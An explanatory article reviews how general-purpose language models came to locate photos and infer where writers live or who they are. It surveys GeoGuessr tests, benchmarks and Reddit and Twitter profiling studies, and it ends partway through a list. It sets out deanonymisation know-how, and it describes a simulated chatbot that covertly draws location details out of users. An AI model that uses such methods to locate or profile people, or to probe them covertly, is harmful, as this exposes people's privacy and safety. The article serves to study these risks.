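# Unintended capabilities of general-purpose language models: the cases of geolocation and author identification

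## What is an unintended capability?

General-purpose language models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often work out where a photo was taken from the picture alone, and can sometimes name the author of an unsigned text. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model correctly identified the beach in a photo from the journalist Kelsey Piper, as Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* recounts. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author of an unpublished 125-word passage, as Piper describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. As far as outsiders know, neither company set out to build these skills.

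An unintended capability is an ability that a model has even though its developers didn't choose any training objective or dataset to produce it. The definition depends on the developers' intentions, so applying it requires some knowledge of how they build these models.

### How developers train a general-purpose model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, set how strongly one unit affects another. A training program gives the network an example, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, then repeats this with the next example. Nobody writes rules into the network. In a network for images, the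 early layers may come to respond to edges and the later ones to faces or objects, though no programmer specified either.

For text, the example is a passage and the task is to guess what comes next. The units are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the average token of OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 0.7 of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If s₁ to sₙ are the tokens of a text x, the probability of the whole text is the product of these predictions:

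p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training lowers a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the tokens in the text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The formula has no separate term for grammar, facts or translation, and anything that improves the model's predictions lowers the loss.

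This first and largest stage is pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Nobody had to label this text, because the model learns to predict the next token, which is already in the text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) points out that earlier methods relied on examples people had annotated by hand, and that the cost of annotation put a practical limit on them. Without that limit, developers can train on far more text than they could ever read, so they cannot know in detail what is in it.

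After pretraining comes post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning, where developers train the model further on datasets chosen for a purpose. It also includes reinforcement learning, where they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer passes a check. Many recent models have also learned in this way to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell which capabilities developers intended, because developers choose particular skills to train in post-training, whereas pretraining has one objective and targets no particular task. Those skills could include geolocation, since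 a photo's coordinates can also be checked.

Images need one more step. In a common design, an encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format that the model uses internally for tokens. The model then processes patches and words as a single sequence, and learns to connect them by training on pictures with their captions or surrounding text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses "large language model" to include models that process images as well as text.

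### Early precedents

Unintended capabilities appeared early in general-purpose language models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They deliberately filtered out pages that were not in English, but the model could still translate a little. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system of the time trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The researchers wrote that the performance surprised them. They called the test zero-shot, although their prompt included example pairs and the term now usually means giving an instruction without worked examples.

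A year later, Brown and colleagues made such prompts their main subject. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and it could learn a task from a few dozen demonstrations in the prompt with no change to its weights, an ability called few-shot learning. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise", but the second claim is too strong. Brown and colleagues had reasoned that, since the loss fell smoothly as models grew, the ability to learn from a prompt might grow too, and they trained GPT-3 to test the idea.

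*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) concludes from such cases that developers can predict a model's loss much more reliably than what the model will be able to do. When developers increase model size, data and computing power together, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. This pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate in advance what loss they will reach with a given budget. But the loss is an average over everything the model predicts, and any single task is such a small part of it that performance on that task can change a great deal while the loss barely moves. The researchers compare this to weather, where a given day is harder to forecast than a season.

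They also pointed out that, whatever a model's scale, whole areas of its competence may stay unknown until somebody tries the right input, because users can type anything. As an example, they asked language models to predict which criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, though they think nobody should use a language model for this. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, even though it had not been trained for the task. COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose, was right 66% of the time. Both are poor predictors, and both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

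### Four meanings of "emergent"

Researchers usually call such abilities emergent, a word that has caused much confusion. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) count at least four uses of it in language-model research in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. Two of them are near opposites: a property that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, and a property that the model learned from its pretraining data. Berti and colleagues (2025) record an even looser use in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which covers every capability that develops implicitly during next-token training.

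Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to most of this. In complexity science, they argue, emergence means that a system allows a new and much shorter description that still predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. It need not be sudden or surprising. This is a fair point about terminology, but it does not answer the practical questions about geolocation and authorship attribution: whether anyone aimed at the ability in training, whether it rises sharply with scale, whether anyone predicted it, and whether people discovered it only after release. An ability can have any one of these properties without the others.

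GPT-3's ability to answer trivia questions was unintended only in the sense that nobody trained the model for it. Given only an instruction, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in the TriviaQA dataset. Accuracy grew smoothly with model size, as earlier work had suggested it would, and OpenAI's researchers reported the result in the paper that introduced the model.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularized the use of "emergent" for abilities that appear sharply. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The standard example is three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full model got 80%. Other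 researchers dispute how real such jumps are. Whether or not they are real, they can occur in abilities that were intended. Rogers and Luccioni cite an experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced such a jump in a small autoencoder's ability to reproduce its input, which was the only thing the network was trained to do.

Forecasts can also fail for skills that training directly targets. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, which is close to what pretraining rewards. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, accuracy rose steadily from 46% to 63%. Then a doubling of size between two later record-holders improved accuracy by only 1.5%, and some researchers argued that continuing to add hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 reached 76% from an instruction alone and 86% with examples in the prompt, 18 points above the previous best. Brown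 and colleagues had bet on scale, though. It is hard to establish that nobody predicted a capability, and the claim often means only that the people who did were in a minority.

Whether a capability counts as discovered late depends mostly on who was looking for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players then found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. OpenAI had already documented GPT-3's range at length, so the ability was neither new nor unforeseen. Ganguli and colleagues use the episode to show how a product that seems to have one purpose can have all the capabilities of the underlying model. Piper's test of Claude also took place after the model's release, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Anthropic already knew what the result would be.

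### No goal, or no data?

The phrase "not trained for it" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the developers did not set the ability as a goal, or that nothing in the training data taught it, which is a much stronger claim. Rogers and Luccioni illustrate the difference with chess. The version of ChatGPT they knew produced moves that looked plausible but were often illegal. It could have learned to do this from the many chess transcripts on the web, even if no one wanted it to play chess. They remark that if "emergent" covers every ability whose source in the data the developers overlooked, then training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

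The stronger claim is almost impossible to prove, because it requires showing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's answers. This cannot be done for commercial models with undisclosed data, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method even for models whose data is open. They conclude that there is no evidence for abilities that are emergent in this sense. Their argument concerns the burden of proof and does not show that every ability has an identifiable source. But Krakauer and colleagues give a reason to expect one. A language model gets its abilities by extracting facts and rules from an environment that already contains them. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence and contrast it with cases such as quartz producing a voltage under pressure, where the effect comes from a great many simple, near-identical parts with no rich input from outside.

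GPT-2's French shows how much training data can differ from what developers intended. Radford and colleagues tried to keep French out, but when they later ran a language detector over the training set, they found 10 megabytes of it, about a five-hundredth of what comparable translation research used. Some English pages also quoted French phrases alongside their translations, so the data contained examples of translation that nobody had put there for that purpose.

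GPT-3's arithmetic is linked more loosely to its training data. Brown and colleagues searched the training set for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 (0.8%). They found only 2 of their 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also looked more like errors in calculation than errors in recall. Copied answers therefore explain very little of the result, but the model could have learned the procedure from the many other sums on the web. Rogers and Luccioni add that searches for exact matches catch only the most obvious overlaps. Saying that something is "in the data" may thus mean that the data contains the answer itself, many examples of the same task, or only the raw material for working it out.

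Photographs on the web come with captions, place names and travel diaries. Articles carry bylines, and forum posts carry usernames. Developers collect text and pictures in bulk, so these pairings enter the training set whether or not anyone wants the model to locate photographs or identify authors. Geolocation and authorship attribution are therefore plausibly unintended in the sense that developers did not aim for them, but the training data very probably taught them. Claude identified Piper as the author of a 125-word passage that Piper had never published. The model could hardly have memorised the passage, but Piper had spent years publishing other prose under a byline.

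## How well can general-purpose models tell where a photo was taken?

Kelsey Piper tried the beach photo on o3 in April 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The photo showed Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. o3's explanation cited the colour and grain of the sand, the medium surf, a kite and California's overcast winters, none of which seems enough to identify one beach. *GeoRC* (2026) is a benchmark for such explanations. Some readers suspected that o3 had used information from outside the image. A photo file can carry GPS coordinates as metadata, and o3 might also have used Piper's internet address or details from earlier conversations.

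Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to rule these explanations out. One of his five test pictures came from Google Street View, and the other four were old personal photos that had never been online. He took a screenshot of each, pasted it into an image editor and saved it again to clear the metadata. He then mirrored it to make it harder to match against Street View. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of his location, so his IP address would not have helped much.

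o3 did best on two pictures that look almost impossible. For a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, it named the Llano Estacado, a region of about 300 by 100 miles that includes the spot, though the exact point it chose was 110 miles off. For a flag planted among rocks on a trekking route in Nepal, it answered "just north-east of Gorak Shep, ±8 km", which was right. It failed on the other three. It placed a dorm room at Sonoma State University in California at Ohio State, although it dated the photo correctly to between 2000 and 2007. It assigned a close-up of a Michigan lawn to the Pacific Northwest. It took a brown patch of the Mekong for the Ganges and listed the Mekong as only its fourth guess. Alexander then uploaded a picture of the whole house that the lawn belonged to, expecting the extra detail to help, and o3 chose a suburb of Minneapolis.

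Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division, narrowly lost to o3 over five rounds. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 got all five countries right and twice landed within a few hundred metres. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into the image files. Simon Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes one case in which the coordinates pointed to Bangkok and o3 rejected them as wrong for a scene from the coffee-growing Andes.

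The false tags are good evidence that o3 was not simply reading metadata, but the match is weak evidence of how it ranks against people. o3 came closer than Patterson in only two of the five rounds and won because those two guesses were very close. It could also search the web, which Patterson thinks helped in the Austrian round. Alexander tried the same pictures and found them too easy, since about half showed a sign with a place name.

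### How GeoGuessr scores a guess

GeoGuessr puts players into a random Street View scene and awards up to 5,000 points for a guess on the map. The company does not publish its scoring rule, but researchers at Stanford reverse-engineered it. For the world map, a guess d kilometres from the true place earns about

5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)

points. A guess 37 km away earns about 4,878 points, one 181 km away 4,429, and one 1,714 km away 1,586. The score halves with every 1,035 km or so. (Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, use 1,491.7 in place of 1,492.7, which changes these scores by about a point at most.)

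The scoring rule suits a game played across the whole world, but it hardly separates good guesses from excellent ones. An error of 500 metres earns 4,998 points and an error of 5 km earns 4,983, though the difference in distance matters a great deal to anyone trying to find a particular house.

Researchers therefore often report the median distance error as well, which is the distance that half of the guesses fall within. The median can hide large misses. One reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* gave o3 ten personal photos. Four guesses were within about 3 km, three were between 230 and 760 km off, and three were on the wrong side of a continent or an ocean, including one that placed a scene from central Illinois in Japan. The median error is about 255 km, but the mean is over 2,000 km. A guess 255 km away would earn about 4,200 points, while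 these ten guesses average about 3,200. A median distance can't be converted into an average score, so two tests of the same model can look inconsistent only because one result is given as a median distance and the other in points.

### Larger tests from 2025

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured this skill before Piper's photo made it famous. The study used 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries, each taken at a random point in or near a city and facing a random direction. Models had to give coordinates from a single still image. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model than o3, had a median error of 183 km. It named the right country 85% of the time and the right city 14% of the time. The median error was 216 km for GPT-4o, 382 km for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 3,512 km for the weakest open-weight (freely downloadable)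 model. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience, some of them the researchers themselves, had a median error of 3,737 km.

By the end of 2024, the best general-purpose models were far better than ordinary people at telling where a photo was taken. According to Alan Ritter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, OpenAI said when it released GPT-4 with vision that the model was not good at geolocation beyond recognising a city or a famous monument. Ritter's team tested such models and found otherwise.

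Jay and colleagues also let some models turn the camera and revise their guess over five rounds, which cut the mean error by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But giving GPT-4o reverse image search results from Google Lens raised its median error from 197 to 368 km, probably because most of the results were irrelevant.

GeoBench, a public leaderboard, used pictures from five maps that GeoGuessr players had made: two general, one urban, one rural and one of photos that users had uploaded. Alexander reported that in spring 2025 its best models were about level with professional players, and that which group scored higher depended on whether one compared means or medians. A Gemini model from Google ranked first, ahead of o3. Small differences in score mean little, though, because the testers gave most models only about 100 images per map, and some of the expensive ones as few as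 20, according to Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page.

The kind of photo matters at least as much as the model. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four datasets in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The most precise model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos resembling social media posts within 1 km of where they were taken, but only 19% of 3,000 Flickr photos. It placed just 12% of 500 street views from around the world within 100 km. About 85% of the photos resembling social media posts contained text, such as a shop sign, which may explain much of the gap.

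Their results also show that a model's measured ability depends partly on how often it answers. o3 gave no usable coordinates for a third of the images, and the smaller o4-mini gave none for 61%, mostly because it refused. This lowered both models' scores at 1 km, but o3 still had the highest accuracy of all 25 models at naming the city and the country.

Newer models are not always better at locating photos. In 2026 the software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, compared three OpenAI models on 200 photos from Wikimedia Commons and two similar public collections. The median error was 83 km for o3, but 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5, which are both much later models. Some of the photos may have been in the models' training data, since all were public, but that would not obviously favour o3, the oldest model.

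### Anthropic's test on 6,000 Flickr photos

The largest gains since then appear in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), a study of how useful its models would be for military intelligence. One test in the study used 6,000 photos with precise location tags from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images. The researchers hid the tags, removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups and computer graphics, and balanced the sample across continents. The models had no search engine or other tools.

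| Model | Median distance error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The first four models are Anthropic's, and Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have nearly the same median, but Kimi K3 landed within 1 km much more often. Opus 5 is much closer to the Mythos models on that measure than on the median, so most of the improvement from Opus to Mythos comes from photos that Opus placed only roughly or got badly wrong.

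Anthropic attributes that improvement to better vision and more knowledge of the world. In its example, a photo showed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town, and Mythos 5 located it correctly. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both matched it to a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet then answered Wellington, while Opus answered Melbourne, which is in Australia.

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Nobody had tested people on these 6,000 photos, so the comparison relies on figures that Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford published in 2024, drawn from 458 GeoGuessr duels. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division (the top 0.01%), 174 km for those in the Master Division, and 1,714 km for those in the much lower Gold Division.

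This is only a proxy, and it could favour either the players or the models. The players could turn around and move along the road, whereas the models had one still frame. But the players had to locate random stretches of road, while the models were given Flickr photos, which people usually take of something worth photographing. A harbour or a cathedral square is easier to place than a roadside. GeoGuessr players have also spent years learning details that matter only in Street View, such as road markings, utility poles and which of Google's camera cars covered which region. Some of this would be useless on a holiday photo, so the same players might do better or worse on Anthropic's set. Mythos Preview's median is a quarter of the Champions', but it is unclear how much of this large gap comes from the difference in pictures.

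The models could also have learned some of the test photos in training, together with their captions or coordinates, because YFCC100M has been public for about a decade. Anthropic therefore repeated the test with photos taken after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends, and found a similar distribution of results. Memory of particular photos can't explain success on these newer ones. The places may still have been familiar to the models, though. For example, the training data probably included photos of Table Mountain from every side, so a photo of it taken in 2026 would not show the models a new place.

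### Unpublished photos and championship rounds

Bellingcat, an investigative group that locates photos and videos as evidence, responded to Anthropic's claim with its own test. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave a range of models 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, and several models placed at least 10 within 1 km. These figures are rough because the sample was small, but they agree well with Anthropic's, and Bellingcat was not testing its own product.

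Postma and Ramalho draw a more cautious conclusion from them. For an investigator, locating a photo means identifying the building it shows, and no model came close to doing this reliably. Even when a model finds the right district faster than any person could, a human can still have to narrow down the last few kilometres. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which going from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as going from 500 km to 50.

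GeoGuesser Bench, from November 2026, has a better human comparison than Anthropic's because people and models were given the same locations. Mao and colleagues took 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups and let 23 models turn, zoom and move through the scenes offline. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model, with an average of 4,352 points, equivalent to a single guess 207 km away. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km.

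The finalists and the models again worked under different conditions. The finalists had one minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. But the finalists could click on a map, whereas the models had to produce coordinates from memory. The models were also compared with the better of two experts in every round, which is a higher standard than any one person would meet. The finals were broadcast, so models might have learned the answers, but most scored higher on 80 other locations that the researchers picked themselves.

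Many of the low scores in this benchmark come from models that did not answer. Across all 23 models, 46% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or replied that it did not know. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on the 80 other locations, but 4,324 on those it answered. Any guess scores more than no answer under this scoring rule, so abstaining is a mistake, though a different one from failing to recognise the place.

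The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The 23 models did not include Opus 5 or either Mythos model, the scenes were roads rather than holiday photos, and occasional large errors lower an average score but barely affect a median. World Cup finalists are also stronger than the average Champion Division player. The tests show that the best general-purpose models now locate typical outdoor photos better than nearly everyone, while the best players still beat most of those models at GeoGuessr.

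### Systems built for the job

Computer scientists worked on geolocation long before general-purpose models could do it. James Hays and Alexei Efros published the first worldwide system, IM2GPS, in 2008. It searched a large database of location-tagged photos for the ones most similar to a new picture. In 2016 Google divided the globe into cells and trained a neural network, PlaNet, to choose the cell where a photo was taken. Smaller cells allow more precise answers but leave fewer training photos in each. PIGEON, which Haas and colleagues published in 2024, also used cells, but started from CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with captions.

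PIGEON was still ahead of the general-purpose models that Jay and colleagues tested on Street View, even when those models could look around. Soon afterwards, general-purpose models overtook it on Flickr photos. On the original IM2GPS test set of 237 photos, PlaNet placed 8% within 1 km and PIGEON 15%, according to figures collected in *GeoMetric* (2026), while GPT-4.1 placed 23% in the test by Grainge and colleagues. On the later set of 3,000 photos, GPT-4.1 placed 19% within 1 km, compared with 11% for PIGEON, as listed in *SpotAgent* (2026). GPT-4.1 may have seen some of the photos in training, because both test sets were public long before OpenAI trained it. Another specialised system, GeoDecoder, did better than PIGEON, placing 22% of the smaller set within 1 km.

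Specialised training seems to have helped for longer with street views from all over the world. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) describes a system that identified the right region for 60% of the test images in OpenStreetView-5M and the right city for 25%. The 500 street views that GPT-4.1 did so badly on in Grainge and colleagues' test came from the same dataset. But the system had been trained on millions of images from that source, and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old by the time *X Marks the Spot* appeared. The test images are also unusually hard for a model that is most accurate on popular places. *Pinpoint* (2026) explains that the makers of the dataset laid a grid over the map and took at most one test image from each square, so that heavily photographed areas would not dominate.

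*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (April 2026) compares a specialised system called GeoSkill with general-purpose models on the 3,000 Flickr photos. GPT-5.2 was slightly better at recognising a particular town, placing 38% of the photos within 25 km compared with GeoSkill's 35%. GeoSkill was better at avoiding large errors, placing 56% within 200 km compared with 49% for GPT-5.2. In Bellingcat's October test, which also included the commercial service GeoSeer and a specialised model called GeoCLIP, the best results all came from general-purpose models.

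Researchers who want the best geolocation system now tend to start from a general-purpose model and add to it. GeoMetric runs on an open model that handles both text and images, and two of the strongest competing systems send queries to GPT-4 with vision and to a commercial model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Where models fail

Some photos contain too little information for anyone to locate them. Alexander's photos of a lawn and a river are examples, and most dorm rooms look alike. Anthropic filtered out photos like those of the lawn and river, and Street View images mostly come from roads and paths, so the headline figures mainly apply to outdoor scenes with visible clues to their location.

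The failures on photos of ordinary places are more revealing. The reader who tried ten photos noticed that o3 did well on tourist destinations, including a resort in Costa Rica that it identified exactly. Alexander came to regard this pattern as the best rule of thumb for when o3 succeeds. Many people visit Piper's beach and the trail in Nepal, but few photograph a residential street in Westland, Michigan. When Alexander tried more pictures of bare mountain slopes, o3 recognised Mount Fuji but not Mount Olympus.

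Newer models still make similar errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* describes how a reviewer gave OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 two holiday photos in November 2026. Both models recognised the Portuguese town of Cascais from a patch of its stone paving, with no landmark in view. The other photo showed a rock arch at Biarritz, in France. Both models placed it on the coast of Portugal, though GPT-6.2 offered western France as an alternative.

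Models also do worse in parts of the world with fewer photos online. One of Alexander's readers showed o3 a clear picture of mountains in Kyrgyzstan, and it guessed Colorado. On a second attempt it suggested Australia, Argentina and several other places, none of them in Central Asia. Another reader uploaded street scenes from Siberia. When the photos showed no flag or Russian text, o3 did not always get the country right, and even when it did, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off.

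*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias more systematically. It used 310 images from YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese site, taken from videos in which people explain step by step how they located a picture. Models scored up to 43% higher on the YouTube images, which mostly show Europe and America, than on the Bilibili images, which mostly show China. The Bilibili puzzles may have been harder, so regional bias may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with the anecdotes.

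Most benchmarks would understate such a bias. Mao and colleagues note that Google has little or no Street View imagery of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. Any test that draws on Street View therefore leaves out many of the places that models have the least information about.

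## How well can they tell where a writer lives?

People who never say where they live often reveal it anyway. The plainest clues are the names of streets, university dormitories, bars, local festivals and metro lines. A sports team or a radio station points to a region, though less reliably, since fans move away. Spelling and dialect give some indication of where a writer is from whatever the subject, and people writing in a second language tend to carry over idioms and word order from their first.

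A language model can sometimes tell where a writer lives from a single phrase. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a comment from someone who kept getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is particularly common. Another of their examples requires combining clues. The writer describes a baptism with repeated dousings in holy water, and a mother pushing her baby around ancient ruins that are now half in the British Museum, which together suggest Athens. To avoid exposing anyone, the researchers invented their published examples, modelling them closely on real comments.

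Most clues are weaker and only work in combination. Suppose someone posts, "The streetcar broke down again, but at least they've painted it a nicer colour." Americans say "streetcar" but write "color", while British and Australian people write "colour" but usually say "tram". Canadians use both words, and Toronto has by far the largest streetcar network in Canada. The words are stronger evidence together than separately, because outside Canada people who use one mostly avoid the other. If the same person writes in late September that Thanksgiving is two weeks away, they almost certainly live in Canada, since the American holiday falls in November.

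Dialect seldom appears without other clues to where a writer lives. A comment that Staab and colleagues wrote to represent Singapore uses the particles "la" and "leh" and the word "kaypoh", meaning a busybody. People in Malaysia use these too, but the writer also wishes that "we" were still part of Malaysia, which identifies the country as Singapore. A correct guess here draws on both the writer's style and the content of the comment.

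### Inferring location from Reddit comments

Researchers built programs to locate writers long before general-purpose models could do it. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) cites a system from 2012 with a median error of 120 km across the continental United States. Such systems learned from large collections of tweets with known coordinates, and some did not need the text. *Twitter User Geolocation Using a Unified Text and Network Prediction Model* (2015) reports that a model based on users' connections with one another did better in tests than models based on what they wrote.

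Reddit provides fewer clues to where its users live. It has no built-in geography, and only a small fraction of posts mention a location, according to *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026). In 2018 Harrigian therefore trained a model on users who had stated where they lived, using their words, the forums they posted in and the hours when they were active.

Staab and colleagues put a user's comments directly into a prompt, without training a model first. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled each profile by hand with up to eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They asked nine models for three guesses at each attribute, and scored the guesses against the 1,066 labels they felt reasonably sure of.

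GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%. On location alone, its first guess was right 86.2% of the time. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%). Larger models did better. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, got 51% of all labels right, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 66%.

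GPT-4's 86% accuracy for location applies to a selected set of Reddit profiles, not to Reddit users in general. The researchers drew comments only from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and many of these forums were devoted to a particular city, state or country. Even so, they assigned only 251 location labels to the 520 profiles, and a profile without a label could not count against the model. A correct answer also did not always identify the writer's city. If a label gave only "United Kingdom", the answer "London" counted as correct.

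The researchers also inferred the labels themselves, without confirmation from the users, so the study measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. The readers had an advantage because they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in harder cases. When a second person relabelled about a quarter of the data, the new labels matched the originals on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4 gave the same answer on 92.7% of those 222.

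GPT-4 and the human labellers differed more in time and cost than in accuracy. Two people each spent seven eight-hour days on the labelling, 112 hours in all, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Staab and colleagues describe this as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, though the speed figure compares one person with eight copies of GPT-4 running at once. One copy would have been about 30 times faster than a person.

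Removing place names gave writers only limited protection. The researchers ran all the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which replaced the places, organisations, events and dates it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell to about 55%. Across all the attributes tested, accuracy fell most on the labels that people had found easiest, from 85% to 44%, and only from 69% to 62% on the hardest. GPT-4's remaining correct answers relied on local expressions and on revealing details that the tool did not detect. Many of these clues, such as the phrase "hook turn", are part of a comment's content rather than its writer's style.

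A chatbot could also draw such details out of people. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both a friendly chatbot that secretly tried to learn such details and 20 invented users told not to reveal where they lived. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot inferred the right location 60% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the invented users.

Later researchers have kept the basic method. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses the prompt template from *Beyond Memorization* to represent the attacker. *GraphProfiler* (2026) makes a useful change by instructing the model to answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support an inference, where the earlier prompt required three guesses.

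### Locating Twitter users from a week of posts

Anthropic's 2026 study of military intelligence tasks, which included the test on Flickr photos, also measured the distance between models' guesses and the places people had posted from. It used GeoText, a public 2010 collection of tweets with coordinates attached. *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015) reports that GeoText has around 380,000 tweets from 9,500 users in the contiguous United States, or about 40 tweets each.

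Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they had sent the most messages. Earlier researchers had used the coordinates of the user's first tweet. Anthropic's method left 1,697 users in the test set. For each one, the models read posts from a single week, with every username replaced by an arbitrary identifier. The models could also use a search tool, but a monitor blocked any query that contained an identifier or copied a run of words from a post.

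| Model | Median distance error | Users for whom it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | over 99% |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | over 99% |
| Opus 5 | 21.7 km | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 km | 87% |
| Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | over 99% |

GLM 5.2, like Kimi K3, is an open-weight model from China. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 727 km. An error of 20 or 30 km usually means the right metropolitan area but the wrong part of it. The models had similar scores, and Kimi K3 came fairly close to the leaders even though it searched for only slightly more than half of the users.

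GeoText had been public for 16 years, so the models might have learned the answers in training. To check, Anthropic gave them only the identifiers of 185 other users and asked where each one lived. The median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 km, while always guessing New York would have given a median error of 677 km for this group. The models had evidently not memorised a table matching identifiers to places. The check would not catch a model that recalled a user's location only on seeing the tweets, but this kind of memory is less likely for obscure posts from 2010. The search logs also contained no attempts to find the dataset.

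At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. By comparison, Mythos Preview alone placed 24% of the Flickr photos that precisely. Anthropic sorted the 135 by how they had given themselves away:

- 95 had mentioned something explicit, such as a dormitory, a named venue, a street or a postcode.
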